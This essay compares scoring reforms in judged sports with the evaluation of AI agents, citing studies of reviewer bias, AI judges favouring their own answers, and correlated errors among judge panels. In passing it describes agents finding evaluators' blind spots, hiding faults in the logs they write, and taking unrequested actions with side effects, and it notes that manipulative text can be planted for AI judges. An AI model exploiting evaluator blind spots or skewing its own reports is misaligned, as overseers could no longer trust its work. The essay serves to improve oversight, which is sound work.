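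It is hard to tell how common this is in panel sports because researchers usually compare the judges' marks with each other, which can't reveal a bent knee that a gymnast has hidden from the whole panel. Cameras could show how often athletes get credit for something that didn't happen, as they do in baseball.

There is reason to expect less hiding of faults in gymnastics than in the training of agents. Judges may sit on several sides of the apparatus, so turning a fault away from one judge can expose it to another. Gymnasts also perform in front of the judges, whereas an agent often writes much of the log that its evaluators read.

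Agents also get far more practice than gymnasts. In the project that produced the robot hand, one system learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the system accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. A gymnast gets a handful of scores at each competition, and the judges may be different next time. A coach would have to notice a blind spot before exploiting it, but an agent can find one by trial and error during training without anyone looking for it.

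An agent is therefore more like a catcher than a gymnast. A catcher works in front of one umpire, who stands in roughly the same place for every pitch, and gets an immediate verdict on dozens of pitches a game. A lone reviewer who always judges an agent from the same kind of log is in much the same position as that umpire.

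## Do evaluators of AI favour known names and their own side?

People and AI models both judge the same work differently when the name on it changes, though some names make no detectable difference. AI models that act as judges also favour their own answers, even when the names are hidden. People who build AI systems have a conflict of interest when they evaluate them and may mark them too generously, but nobody seems to have measured such a bias.

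### The same code by a junior or a senior engineer

Researchers can run the same kind of reputation experiment on computer code as on skating and gymnastics. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code. They randomly labelled the code's author as a junior or principal engineer, and as having used AI or not.

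The AI label had no detectable effect, but the author's supposed rank did. Engineers rated the code about 0.15 standard deviations better when they thought a principal engineer had written it, and the author's competence about 0.18 higher. They also thought the same code was more secure. Rank didn't affect how many comments they left or whether they would recommend the author for a job.

Some engineers may have missed the AI label, which was in the short message describing the change. Only 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the label mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on code without it.

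Other studies have found a penalty for using AI. Butler and colleagues cite research by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants used AI to write code, so familiarity with AI could explain why the results differ.

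People may also spend longer reviewing work they think is AI's without judging it differently. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code. Participants looked for longer at sections labelled as AI-generated, by up to 60% for complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough inspection. The label also displayed the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review, so they may have spent some of the extra time comparing the two. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone found more faults.

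These results are milder than what people report about themselves. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted code changes less if AI had written them.

### The same story by Queneau or GPT-4

Labels have a clearer effect on judgments of literary style. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 ways. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of the retellings from the English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. In their 2025 experiments, 556 people and 13 AI models chose which version better matched the intended style, such as science fiction or Cockney slang.

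Each person compared five pairs. Some people saw no names, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped, so that GPT-4's version seemed to be Queneau's. The AI models did the same task. This is how often each group chose GPT-4's version:

| Names shown | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the names raised the share choosing GPT-4's version by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among AI models. These figures compare swapped names with correct ones, so each is roughly twice the effect of adding either set of names to unlabelled work. Among people, the correct names lowered GPT-4's share by 7.5 points from the unlabelled level, and the swapped names raised it by 6.2.

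The labels named Queneau, so participants may have been responding to his fame as well as to human authorship. Haverals and Martin tested this with the AI models by describing the authors as "an award-winning AI" and "a human", and the bias was about as large. They didn't run this test with people, so the 13.7 points could partly reflect Queneau's reputation.

People were harder to sway when there was a rule to check. One exercise bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. AI models chose that version in 11 of 38 trials when it was correctly labelled as GPT-4's and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as Queneau's. People chose it in 12 of 31 trials under GPT-4's name and 6 of 33 under Queneau's, so Queneau's name didn't help it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a name matters less to people when they can see that the work is wrong.

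The models also changed their reasons to fit the names. When the labels were correct, the models praised the phonetic spelling in Queneau's Cockney version as authentic. When the labels were swapped, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same text "nearly incomprehensible". An AI judge's written explanation is therefore poor evidence that the name didn't influence the verdict.

### An American chatbot and a Chinese one

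A label can also change whether people like a system without changing what they think it can do. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot they believed was either American or Chinese. Both groups were actually debating GPT-4o, which argued against each participant's stated beliefs.

Before the debate, participants trusted the Chinese chatbot's honesty and good intentions less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they thought it was just as competent, and it changed their minds about as much. Participants across both groups moved an average of ten points towards the chatbot's position on a scale from 0 to 100.

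This differs from national bias in sport, where the judge's mark helps a compatriot win. The participants weren't marking the chatbots against each other, and both companies were fictional. A judge who had to choose between an American and a Chinese model for an important job might be more influenced by distrust of the developer.

None of these experiments asked people to judge an agent's work under different names. A suitable one would show reviewers the same trace and result, attributed at random to a famous or unknown developer, and count the faults they found, but no such experiment seems to exist. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of how fatigue and excessive trust affect people who review AI-written code.

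### What people do after 750 sessions

People who use an agent every day can form an opinion of it without relying on its brand name. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions.

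Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. But the technology news site The Decoder, citing the same figures, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

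The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful supervision than it seems. A new user who dislikes a proposed action can refuse it when the agent asks, while a user who has switched off approvals has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to checking. In 17% of cases, they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

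The experienced users were also unusual. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent would probably have given up long before reaching 750. The 20% and 40% therefore come partly from different people, and don't show how much any one user relaxed.

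### When is it sensible to stop looking?

Trust can be too high or too low. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) distinguishes automation bias, which is excessive confidence in automated recommendations, from algorithm aversion, which is discounting a system's advice after seeing it make a few errors. An approval rate alone can't show either, because the right amount of checking depends on the task. A check is worthwhile if:

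chance of a mistake × chance that the check finds it × cost of the mistake > cost of the check

Suppose an agent gets one step in 100 wrong, and a half-minute check finds half of the mistakes. If a mistake takes 20 minutes to repair, each check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.1 minutes, so checking every step wastes time. If a mistake deletes a database that would take 20 hours to rebuild, each check saves an average of 6 minutes and is well worth doing.

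A good track record makes mistakes less likely, so it is sensible to check a reliable agent less often. But deleting a database does the same damage however reliable the agent has been. A user can sensibly stop checking text edits and still approve deletions, but switching off every approval may be complacent. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in a broader sample of agents were irreversible, so most approvals probably prevent little harm, but switching them all off also removes the check on the irreversible actions.

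A track record can also be misleading, because it includes only the mistakes the user noticed. Suppose an agent gets 10 tasks in every 100 wrong. A user who notices four of the mistakes thinks the agent is right 96% of the time and starts checking less. In the next 100 tasks the user notices only two, so the agent seems to have improved to 98%. Its error rate hasn't changed, but the user now sees even more reason to relax. A small coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggested that one success may have a similar effect.

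Asking for more approvals doesn't necessarily help, because users who click "yes" without reading check no more than those who switched approvals off. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated requests, and offers a mode in which they approve a whole plan instead.

There is some evidence that people who give agents more freedom have more expertise in the subject of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and 12 per instruction from an expert in the task's subject. Novices' sessions reached "verified success", which requires evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level and above.

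However, Claude rated both the users' expertise and the success of their sessions from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, and a session that went well may have made the user look more expert. Passing tests is also limited evidence, since it can't rule out a silent defect. The study suggests that delegating more can go with better results, but the relevant expertise is knowledge of the task, which isn't the same as having used the agent 750 times.

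### Do AI judges favour their own answers?

Developers often use AI models to judge the output of other models, because people are slower and more expensive. This creates the nearest counterpart to national bias, since a judge may be marking its own output or that of another model from the same company.

AI models favour their own side when recommending products. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But the models weren't evaluating any work, so this shows a brand preference rather than an error in judging.

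In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write blog posts on ten topics and then choose the best post on each. The judges saw the posts with no model names, the correct names or false names. Changing the names moved their choices by up to 50 percentage points and their ratings of qualities such as coherence by up to 12.

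Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time when the posts had no names, 11% under its own name and 51% under Claude's. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without names, 60% under its own name and 18% under Gemini's. This looks more like reputation bias than loyalty, because all three models, including Gemini, tended to favour posts labelled "Claude" and mark down those labelled "Gemini". The test used only 30 posts and three models, so the ranking of the names may not hold elsewhere.

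A larger medical study seems to disagree about whether names matter. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without knowing who had written them. The measure of self-preference resembles the one for national bias in sport:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

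A model's self-preference is how many places higher it ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. The average self-preference was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Removing the detailed marking criteria made almost no difference.

The measure slightly overstates how far each judge promotes its own answer. When a judge moves its own answer up, it moves others down, so each answer ranks lower with the other judges than it would if they didn't favour their own. If every judge promotes its own answer by the same amount, this effect accounts for an eighth of the 1.22 places, and each judge actually promotes its own answer by about 1.07 places.

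Ansari and colleagues then had the models judge 200 of the questions again with the correct names showing:

| Judge | Self-preference, names hidden | Self-preference, names shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.98 | 2.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.26 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
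| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Average | 1.24 | 1.15 |

Showing the names reduced self-preference by 0.09 places, about 8% of the total. The fall is small but probably not due to chance.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The medical study measures only the gap between how a model judges its own answers and how the other models judge them. If the name "Claude" made all eight judges rank Claude's answers higher, that gap wouldn't change, just as comparing judges on a panel can't reveal an error they all share. The measure can therefore show that names don't increase self-preference, but not whether they create a reputation bias.

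The blog posts fit this explanation. Without names, Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time and the other two judges chose them 7–12% of the time, a gap of at least 33 points. With the correct names, Gemini chose them 11% of the time and the others almost never did, so the gap shrank to about 11 points. A measure like the medical study's would have shown much less self-preference by Gemini with names than without, even though the names changed the results a great deal.

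The medical judges may also have had little reason to see any name as their own, because their instructions told them to act as an expert American doctor. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), telling Gemini its real identity made it assess people or technology associated with Gemini more favourably, relative to those associated with a competitor, in all 12 versions of the test. A name might therefore influence a judge more when the judge has just been told its own identity.

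Most of the self-preference in the medical study doesn't depend on names. The most likely explanation is style. A model's answers have typical lengths, formats and ways of arguing, and the training that produced these features may also have led the model to rate them highly. A model could therefore favour its own answers without recognising them, just as skating judges may favour compatriots only because they share a style.

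Blind comparison stops judges from reacting to a name, but they still see the style, which may reveal the author or simply appeal to them. People who use one model every day might also recognise its style, although the medical study tested only AI judges.

The self-preference might also be partly justified. An OpenAI model could be right about a good feature of its answer that the other models undervalue. The doctors' review was incomplete, so there was no independent standard to check this against. But all eight models favoured their own answers, including the two whose answers ranked lowest overall, and they can't all have been right about their own answers when the other judges were wrong.

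How much this affects agents' work is unknown, but AI agents already review a lot of it. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 sets of code changes that an AI agent had written and an AI product had reviewed. Among these, Microsoft's Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the sets it had written.

Three of the four AI products for which the comparison was possible made 58–65% more comments when reviewing their own work, though we might expect fewer if they went easy on it. But a few changes with very many comments produced most of that difference, and the products may have been reviewing different kinds of code. A comment can also be a trivial suggestion, so the count doesn't show whether the reviewer was strict.

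### Developers who assess their own models

There is good evidence that people who assess their own company's AI have a conflict of interest, but apparently no one has directly measured whether their marks are biased. A company has a conflict of interest whenever it assesses a product it sells, which is a reason to expect bias, even though the assessment may be fair. Measuring the bias would mean comparing the company's marks with those that independent evaluators give the same work.

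Anthropic had a stake in the results of its two studies of Claude Code. It sells the agent, chose what to measure and used its own model to classify the sessions. It also concluded that good oversight doesn't require approving every action, which suits its commercial interests because its customers want to leave the agent running. But the argument about serious and minor mistakes supports that conclusion regardless of who makes it. Anthropic also published the rise in automatic approvals, which critics could easily use against it.

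Using Claude as the classifier is a more specific concern, because the medical study found self-preference in both Claude models it tested. If Claude rates Claude Code's work too highly, the success rates will be too high. Comparisons between groups are safer, because the bias cancels out of the difference between novices' and experts' success rates if it raises both by the same amount.

Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions, but they compared the classifications with automatic records where they could. Outsiders can check even less. A developer that assesses its own model is like a skating panel that draws every judge from the skater's country and publishes only the total score.

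The method from sport could still measure the bias. Staff from several developers would mark the same outputs, including some from their own company's model. Researchers would then compare each person's marks with those from the other companies' staff, after adjusting for how strict that person usually is. Higher marks for their own company's model would need careful interpretation, because employees may understand that model's work better or may have helped to decide what its good answers look like. The method would also miss a company's choices about which tests to run and which results to publish.

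## Which scoring reforms from sport could improve the evaluation of AI agents?

The most useful reforms to borrow are probably showing reviewers different evidence and testing them on cases with known answers. Hiding names takes little effort and is worth doing in comparisons. Dropping extreme marks needs the most caution, because the extreme mark on a safety check may come from the only reviewer who saw the fault. Most of the direct evidence comes from AI models used as judges, which researchers can test thousands of times at little cost. Few studies have tried these reforms on people who review agents.

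### Giving reviewers different views

Suppose a trace hides 40% of an agent's faults, and a reviewer catches 70% of the faults it shows. One reviewer then catches 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of all the faults. More reviewers of the same trace will overlook fewer of the visible faults, but none of them can see the hidden ones:

share caught by n reviewers = 0.6 × (1 − 0.3ⁿ)

Three reviewers who read the same log catch about 58% of the faults, and adding more reviewers can't raise that above 60%, because the log hides the other 40%. Two reviewers can catch more if one reads the log and the other sees a different trace, such as screenshots, even if that trace also hides 40% of the faults. Each reviewer alone misses 58% of the faults. If their misses are independent, 0.58 × 0.58 = 34% of the faults escape both, and together they catch 66%.

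| Reviewers | All read the same trace | Each reads a different trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 55% | 66% |
| 3 | 58% | 80% |
| Very many | 60% | nearly 100% |

The last column assumes that faults are missing from each trace independently. That would be wrong if one trace were a summary of the other. If three quarters of the faults missing from one trace are also missing from the other, two reviewers catch only about 60%. If no fault is missing from both, they catch 74%, so a second trace is more useful when it shows what the first leaves out.

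Both columns also assume that reviewers miss different faults. If all reviewers instead spotted only the same 70% of visible faults, adding reviewers to the same trace would not raise the original 42%, but adding a second trace would still raise it to 59%.

An evaluator who sees only an agent's final reply can seem to detect faults that they can't see. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested AI judges on agent runs with faults that left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the reply flagged 20% to 26% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. But it flagged the fault-free versions just as often, because their replies were identical, so it wasn't detecting the faults.

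*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) already varies what AI judges see. Some get the agent's reasoning and code, some get the recorded screens and files, and some get both. The judges' instructions include a warning that the recordings may contain text written to manipulate an AI agent, so adding recordings can also mislead an AI judge.

Giving reviewers extra views of an agent's work takes time and may expose private data. Screenshots that would show a wrong payment might also show the customer's bank balance. The bank's confirmation of the amount and recipient may be enough instead. Two reviewers with independent traces catch more faults than any number of reviewers with the same trace, so time and money are better spent on a second trace than on a third reviewer.

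### Hiding the names

Blinding is meant to reduce reputation bias and favouritism. In one of the most thorough attempts, *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) had evaluators at seven universities compare programs that control a robot arm. For each comparison, a central server picked two programs at random without naming them. The evaluator set up a scene, chose a task, and ran both programs from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluator then scored each program's progress from 0 to 100, said which program was better and explained why.

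RoboArena's ranking, from 612 blind comparisons, was closer to a reference ranking based on 4,284 runs than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks was. The two methods also used different tasks, so this result doesn't show how much blinding helped. RoboArena also had an advantage because the reference ranking came from the same tasks and evaluators as its blind comparisons. The blinding may be incomplete too. Evaluators see the internet address of the server that runs each program, and they might recognise it because developers are expected to host their own programs.

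*CoArena* (2026) applies blind comparison to computer agents. The judge sees two complete runs side by side, can replay the steps and open the files, and learns the agents' names only after voting. The judge can also call both runs unacceptable, whereas in a simple preference vote the better of two failures would win.

The best-known blind comparison is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where members of the public vote between answers from two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and chance gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, even if every vote is blind and honest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that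 developers can also tune their models to the formats and topics popular on the site.

Hiding the names doesn't hide a model's style. AI judges in the medical study favoured their own answers without seeing names, and Ansari and colleagues found the same in simulated consultations, where the effect was about half as large. The order of the answers also affects verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even one of the stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped. Blind comparisons should therefore randomise the order or judge each pair in both orders.

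A more serious objection is that blinding removes useful knowledge. A reviewer who knows that an agent often invents prices will check the prices. When agents are being compared, the organisers could give reviewers a single checklist of all the agents' known weaknesses, without saying which agent has which. But someone deciding whether to let an agent run the payroll has no reason to ignore its record.

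### How independent are AI judges?

Nine people rarely review the same piece of an agent's work, but it is easy to have nine AI models do so. Developers often use panels of models and combine their marks by averaging or majority vote, although the models share many errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

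effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges at that correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel got 72.0% of the answers right, and the best single model got 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

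Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on a test with more definite answers, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges. Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the sentence tasks. This suggests that human panels are more independent, though the estimate treats people as interchangeable.

A panel of better models isn't necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model was right 91–93% of the time on one set of comparisons, but the models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Strong models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company.

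Part of this correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key. If a reference answer is wrong, good judges will all seem to err on it, and with so few errors in total, a handful of bad reference answers could raise the correlation considerably. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that a cheaper kind of judging model had confidently got wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected. One explanation the paper considers is that the marking criteria may have pointed clearly to an answer that differed from the official one. That seems less likely for the 12 errors on medical cases, where the doctors who set the answers had been unanimous.

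Making a panel more independent helps only if the added judges are good enough. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, which raised it from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

Panels still have some value. In tests on judging sentiment and toxicity, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that adding a second judge reduced bias the most and that going beyond three judges reduced it little further. A small panel whose members see different evidence is probably better than a large one whose members all read the same trace.

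### Trimming the marks of AI judges

Trimming protects against one judge's wild mark, but not against errors that the whole panel shares. Unlike a sports judge, an AI judge can produce a wild mark when, for example, its reply is garbled and the software records zeros for everything. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) found garbled replies in 0.6% of cases on one test and 3.4% on another, where the rate for the smallest model reached 33%.

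In one study, panels of three models marked pieces of writing on several qualities, and 30% of their marks were then replaced with random extremes. For one panel, the typical error was about 1.45 with plain averaging and 1.18 with a form of median. With no deliberate corruption, the median-based method usually made scores less than 1% worse, and 6.4% worse at most. It therefore protects against corrupted marks with little loss of accuracy, though software can often recognise and discard a garbled reply, which is simpler.

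In ordinary conditions, trimming makes little difference. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared several ways of combining marks from five AI judges. The numbers are correlations with human ratings, where 1 would mean that the panel ranked everything as people did:

| How the marks are combined | News summaries | Chat replies | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.521 | 0.672 | 0.416 |
| Median | 0.523 | 0.643 | 0.406 |
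| Trimmed mean | 0.538 | 0.674 | 0.418 |
| Weighted by estimated reliability | 0.556 | 0.705 | 0.426 |

The trimmed mean was slightly better than the plain average on all three tests, while the median was worse on two. Ahn's own method, which needs no human ratings, did best. It gives more weight to judges whose marks closely follow the quality the panel as a whole seems to detect. But if most of the panel shares an error, a judge who avoids it will look unreliable and lose influence. Gymnastics has the same problem when it grades judges against the panel's median.

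### When only one reviewer raises the alarm

Checking for harm is very different from ranking chat replies. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses the median of five AI judges' harm scores. If one judge gives 0.6 and the other four give about 0.1, the median is about 0.1. That is the right result if the 0.6 is a mistake, but the judge who gave it may be the only one who noticed a dangerous dose.

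The risk is greater when reviewers see different traces. In the earlier example, three reviewers with different traces catch 80% of the faults if somebody follows up every report. If a fault counts only when at least two reviewers report it, they catch 38%, which is less than one reviewer would catch alone. Three reviewers of the same trace would catch 47% under that rule, so a majority vote makes different traces a disadvantage. Trimming has the same effect, because dropping the highest and lowest of three yes-or-no marks leaves the majority's answer.

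Some evidence suggests that letting a minority of judges reject an output catches more bad work. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 AI models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges accepted nearly all the good feedback, but most judges rejected less than a quarter of the bad feedback. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the bad feedback. Rejecting anything that at least four judges voted to reject raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the good feedback.

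That rule also rejected more good feedback than bad. About 7.5% of the feedback was bad, so in 1,000 pieces the rule would reject about 23 bad ones and about 42 good ones. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold of four because it best estimated each model's overall success rate, so another threshold may be better for catching dangerous faults. Their experiment supports paying attention to a minority, but it doesn't show that a single objection should block anything.

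When only one reviewer raises an alarm, that reviewer should therefore say where the fault is, and somebody should check that file, payment or message. If three reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of sound tasks, independently of one another, about 14% of sound tasks will be flagged at least once, so following up every complaint would take a lot of work. A follow-up makes sense for a possible data leak but not for an awkward sentence. An organisation can still trim marks when it ranks agents, provided it looks at reports of serious harm before it combines the marks.

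### Who should choose the evaluators?

Having a neutral body appoint evaluators could reduce the pressure on them to favour whoever selects them. The reform would also need to control which work they judge. RoboArena's server chooses the programs at random, so evaluators can't pick weak rivals for their own program. They also earn credits for evaluating other people's programs and can use those credits to have their own evaluated.

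*DLawBench* (2026), which tests AI models on legal consultations, removes a possible source of favouritism by excluding AI judges made by the same company as the model under test. The benchmark then has to adjust for how strict the missing judge usually is, as is also necessary when a skating judge stands aside.

Freeskiing goes further and requires every judge on a panel to represent a different country, as Krumer and colleagues note. An AI panel could similarly have only one judge per developer. That limits how much any one company's self-preference can affect a score, but it doesn't make the judges' errors independent. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the panel was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, slightly less than before.

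An evaluator's neutrality also depends on who pays it. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue. The service's customers include the AI developers Arena ranks. In October, Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI and that it was starting to take on that role (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

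Arena sells evaluations to developers and also decides which variants to test, what to publish and who gets the data. Those decisions caused trouble in 2025. The sales don't prove that the rankings are biased, and the public still casts the votes. No study seems to have tested whether neutral appointment makes AI evaluations more accurate. In gymnastics, the judges the federation handpicked were no more accurate than the others.

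### Testing evaluators on known cases

Sports federations often have to grade judges against the rest of the panel. Researchers evaluating AI agents can instead construct cases where they know the correct answer, which can reveal errors that the whole panel shares.

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a test in October. People wrote pairs of similar instructions for computer tasks and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Each recording was an example of correct work when matched with its own instruction, and swapping the instructions within a pair produced examples that looked finished but broke the request, such as a logo with a pentagon where the user had asked for a triangle. The test has 1,373 cases, with a median length of about 121 steps.

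The best AI judge, GPT-5.5, averaged 80.9% on the harder cases, where guessing would score 50%. The average hides large differences in the errors that judges make:

| Judge | Correct work accepted | Incorrect work rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

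Claude and Qwen have similar averages, but Qwen accepts far more incorrect work. That would make it a poor choice for checking payments, though it might be acceptable where rejecting good work is the worse mistake. Tools that let a judge search through the recording helped GPT-5.5, raising its average from 68.6% to 80.9%, but hurt Qwen, whose average fell from 77.6% to 70.4%.

These 528 cases were the harder ones, selected because other models had often got them wrong. Several judges scored above 90% on the easier cases, and newer models may also do better. The faults were near misses in work done by people, so the results don't show how well the judges would spot an agent that had crashed or was stuck in a loop.

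It is also hard to be sure of the right answer. Lù and colleagues discarded 327 of the 850 recordings that were supposed to show correct work, because reviewers couldn't resolve their doubts about them. Checking the 850 incorrect examples took 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes each.

Known cases can help to correct a biased judge as well as expose one. Suppose tests show that a judge accepts 96% of good work and 75% of bad work. It now accepts 94% of a new agent's work. If g is the share that is really good, then:

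0.94 = 0.96 × g + 0.75 × (1 − g)

This gives g = 90%, so the judge's figure was about four points too high. Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version with 14 judges and reduced the largest error in a model's estimated success rate from 2.8 percentage points with the best voting rule to 1.2. The correction can be fragile, because in my example one extra point in the judge's acceptance rate raises the estimate by almost five points. The method also assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model, which isn't true if the judge favours its own answers.

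Researchers can sometimes test for a bias without knowing the right mark. *VoirDire* (2026) changes features that shouldn't matter, such as an answer's length or formatting, and measures how much the judges' marks change. It then gives less weight to patterns in the marks that shift with those features. This reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining AI judges' marks, but it can correct only biases that someone thought to test for.

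Human reviewers can take similar tests. Wang and colleagues had annotators complete two sample tasks and checked the results against reference answers before the annotators could work on OSWorld-Pro, the project that labelled every step of agents' work. Feedback on known cases may also help people improve, as it seemed to in the coding experiment with silent defects. Test cases have to resemble the real work, and reviewers shouldn't be able to tell which cases are tests, because they may try harder on those.

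### Publishing each evaluator's marks

Publishing each judge's marks lets outsiders look for favouritism and shared errors. Without individual marks, nobody could have calculated that nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones. Acharya and colleagues published about 28,000 sets of marks from their 13 judges, so other researchers can test different ways of combining them without paying to run the models again.

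Publishing marks may affect human and AI judges differently. People who evaluate their employer's product may face the same conflicting pressures as skating judges. An AI judge has no career to protect, so publishing its marks helps people detect its errors but is unlikely to discourage them.

Developers can also learn what evaluators like from published marks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data from Chatbot Arena could improve a model's result on a related test by up to 112%. An evaluator could delay publishing marks until the tasks are retired. Marks for a private task may need to stay private, since the explanation of a mark can reveal as much as the trace.

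### Separate marks for outcome and conduct

Skating scores a programme's difficulty separately from its quality. Agents could similarly receive one mark for whether they did the job and another for how they did it. This could help stop evaluators from overlooking bad conduct when the result looks good.

AI judges often make that error. Lù and colleagues' main judges identified harmful side effects less reliably than any other type of failure. In one case, an agent completed the work but sent a message to a company's all-staff channel, which the user hadn't asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the work, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

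*BTS-AgentBench* (2026) examined 216 failed agent runs and found that 57% had passed the check on the final answer. The record of the agent's steps added information about the failure in 93.5% of all 216. These shares are high partly because the benchmark requires agents to follow certain steps, so a run can fail even when its answer is right.

*EVIDENT* (2026) scores whether an agent completed the task separately from whether the evidence supports its answer. The AI judge must list what the screenshots show before it decides whether the agent succeeded. It can't count the agent's thoughts as evidence unless the same information appears on the screen. This should make it harder for a convincing account from the agent to influence what the judge notices.

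An agent's conduct is harder to mark than its results. Wang and colleagues compared AI judges with people on each step of an agent's work. On a scale up to 100, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3 for recognising when a step completed part of the task, close to the 97.6 people scored. It scored only 74.7 for recognising whether a step made progress, while people scored 94.1. Running it on the tasks cost about $250, whereas people spent more than 5,000 hours labelling them. It may therefore make sense to use AI judges for most results and people for doubtful conduct.

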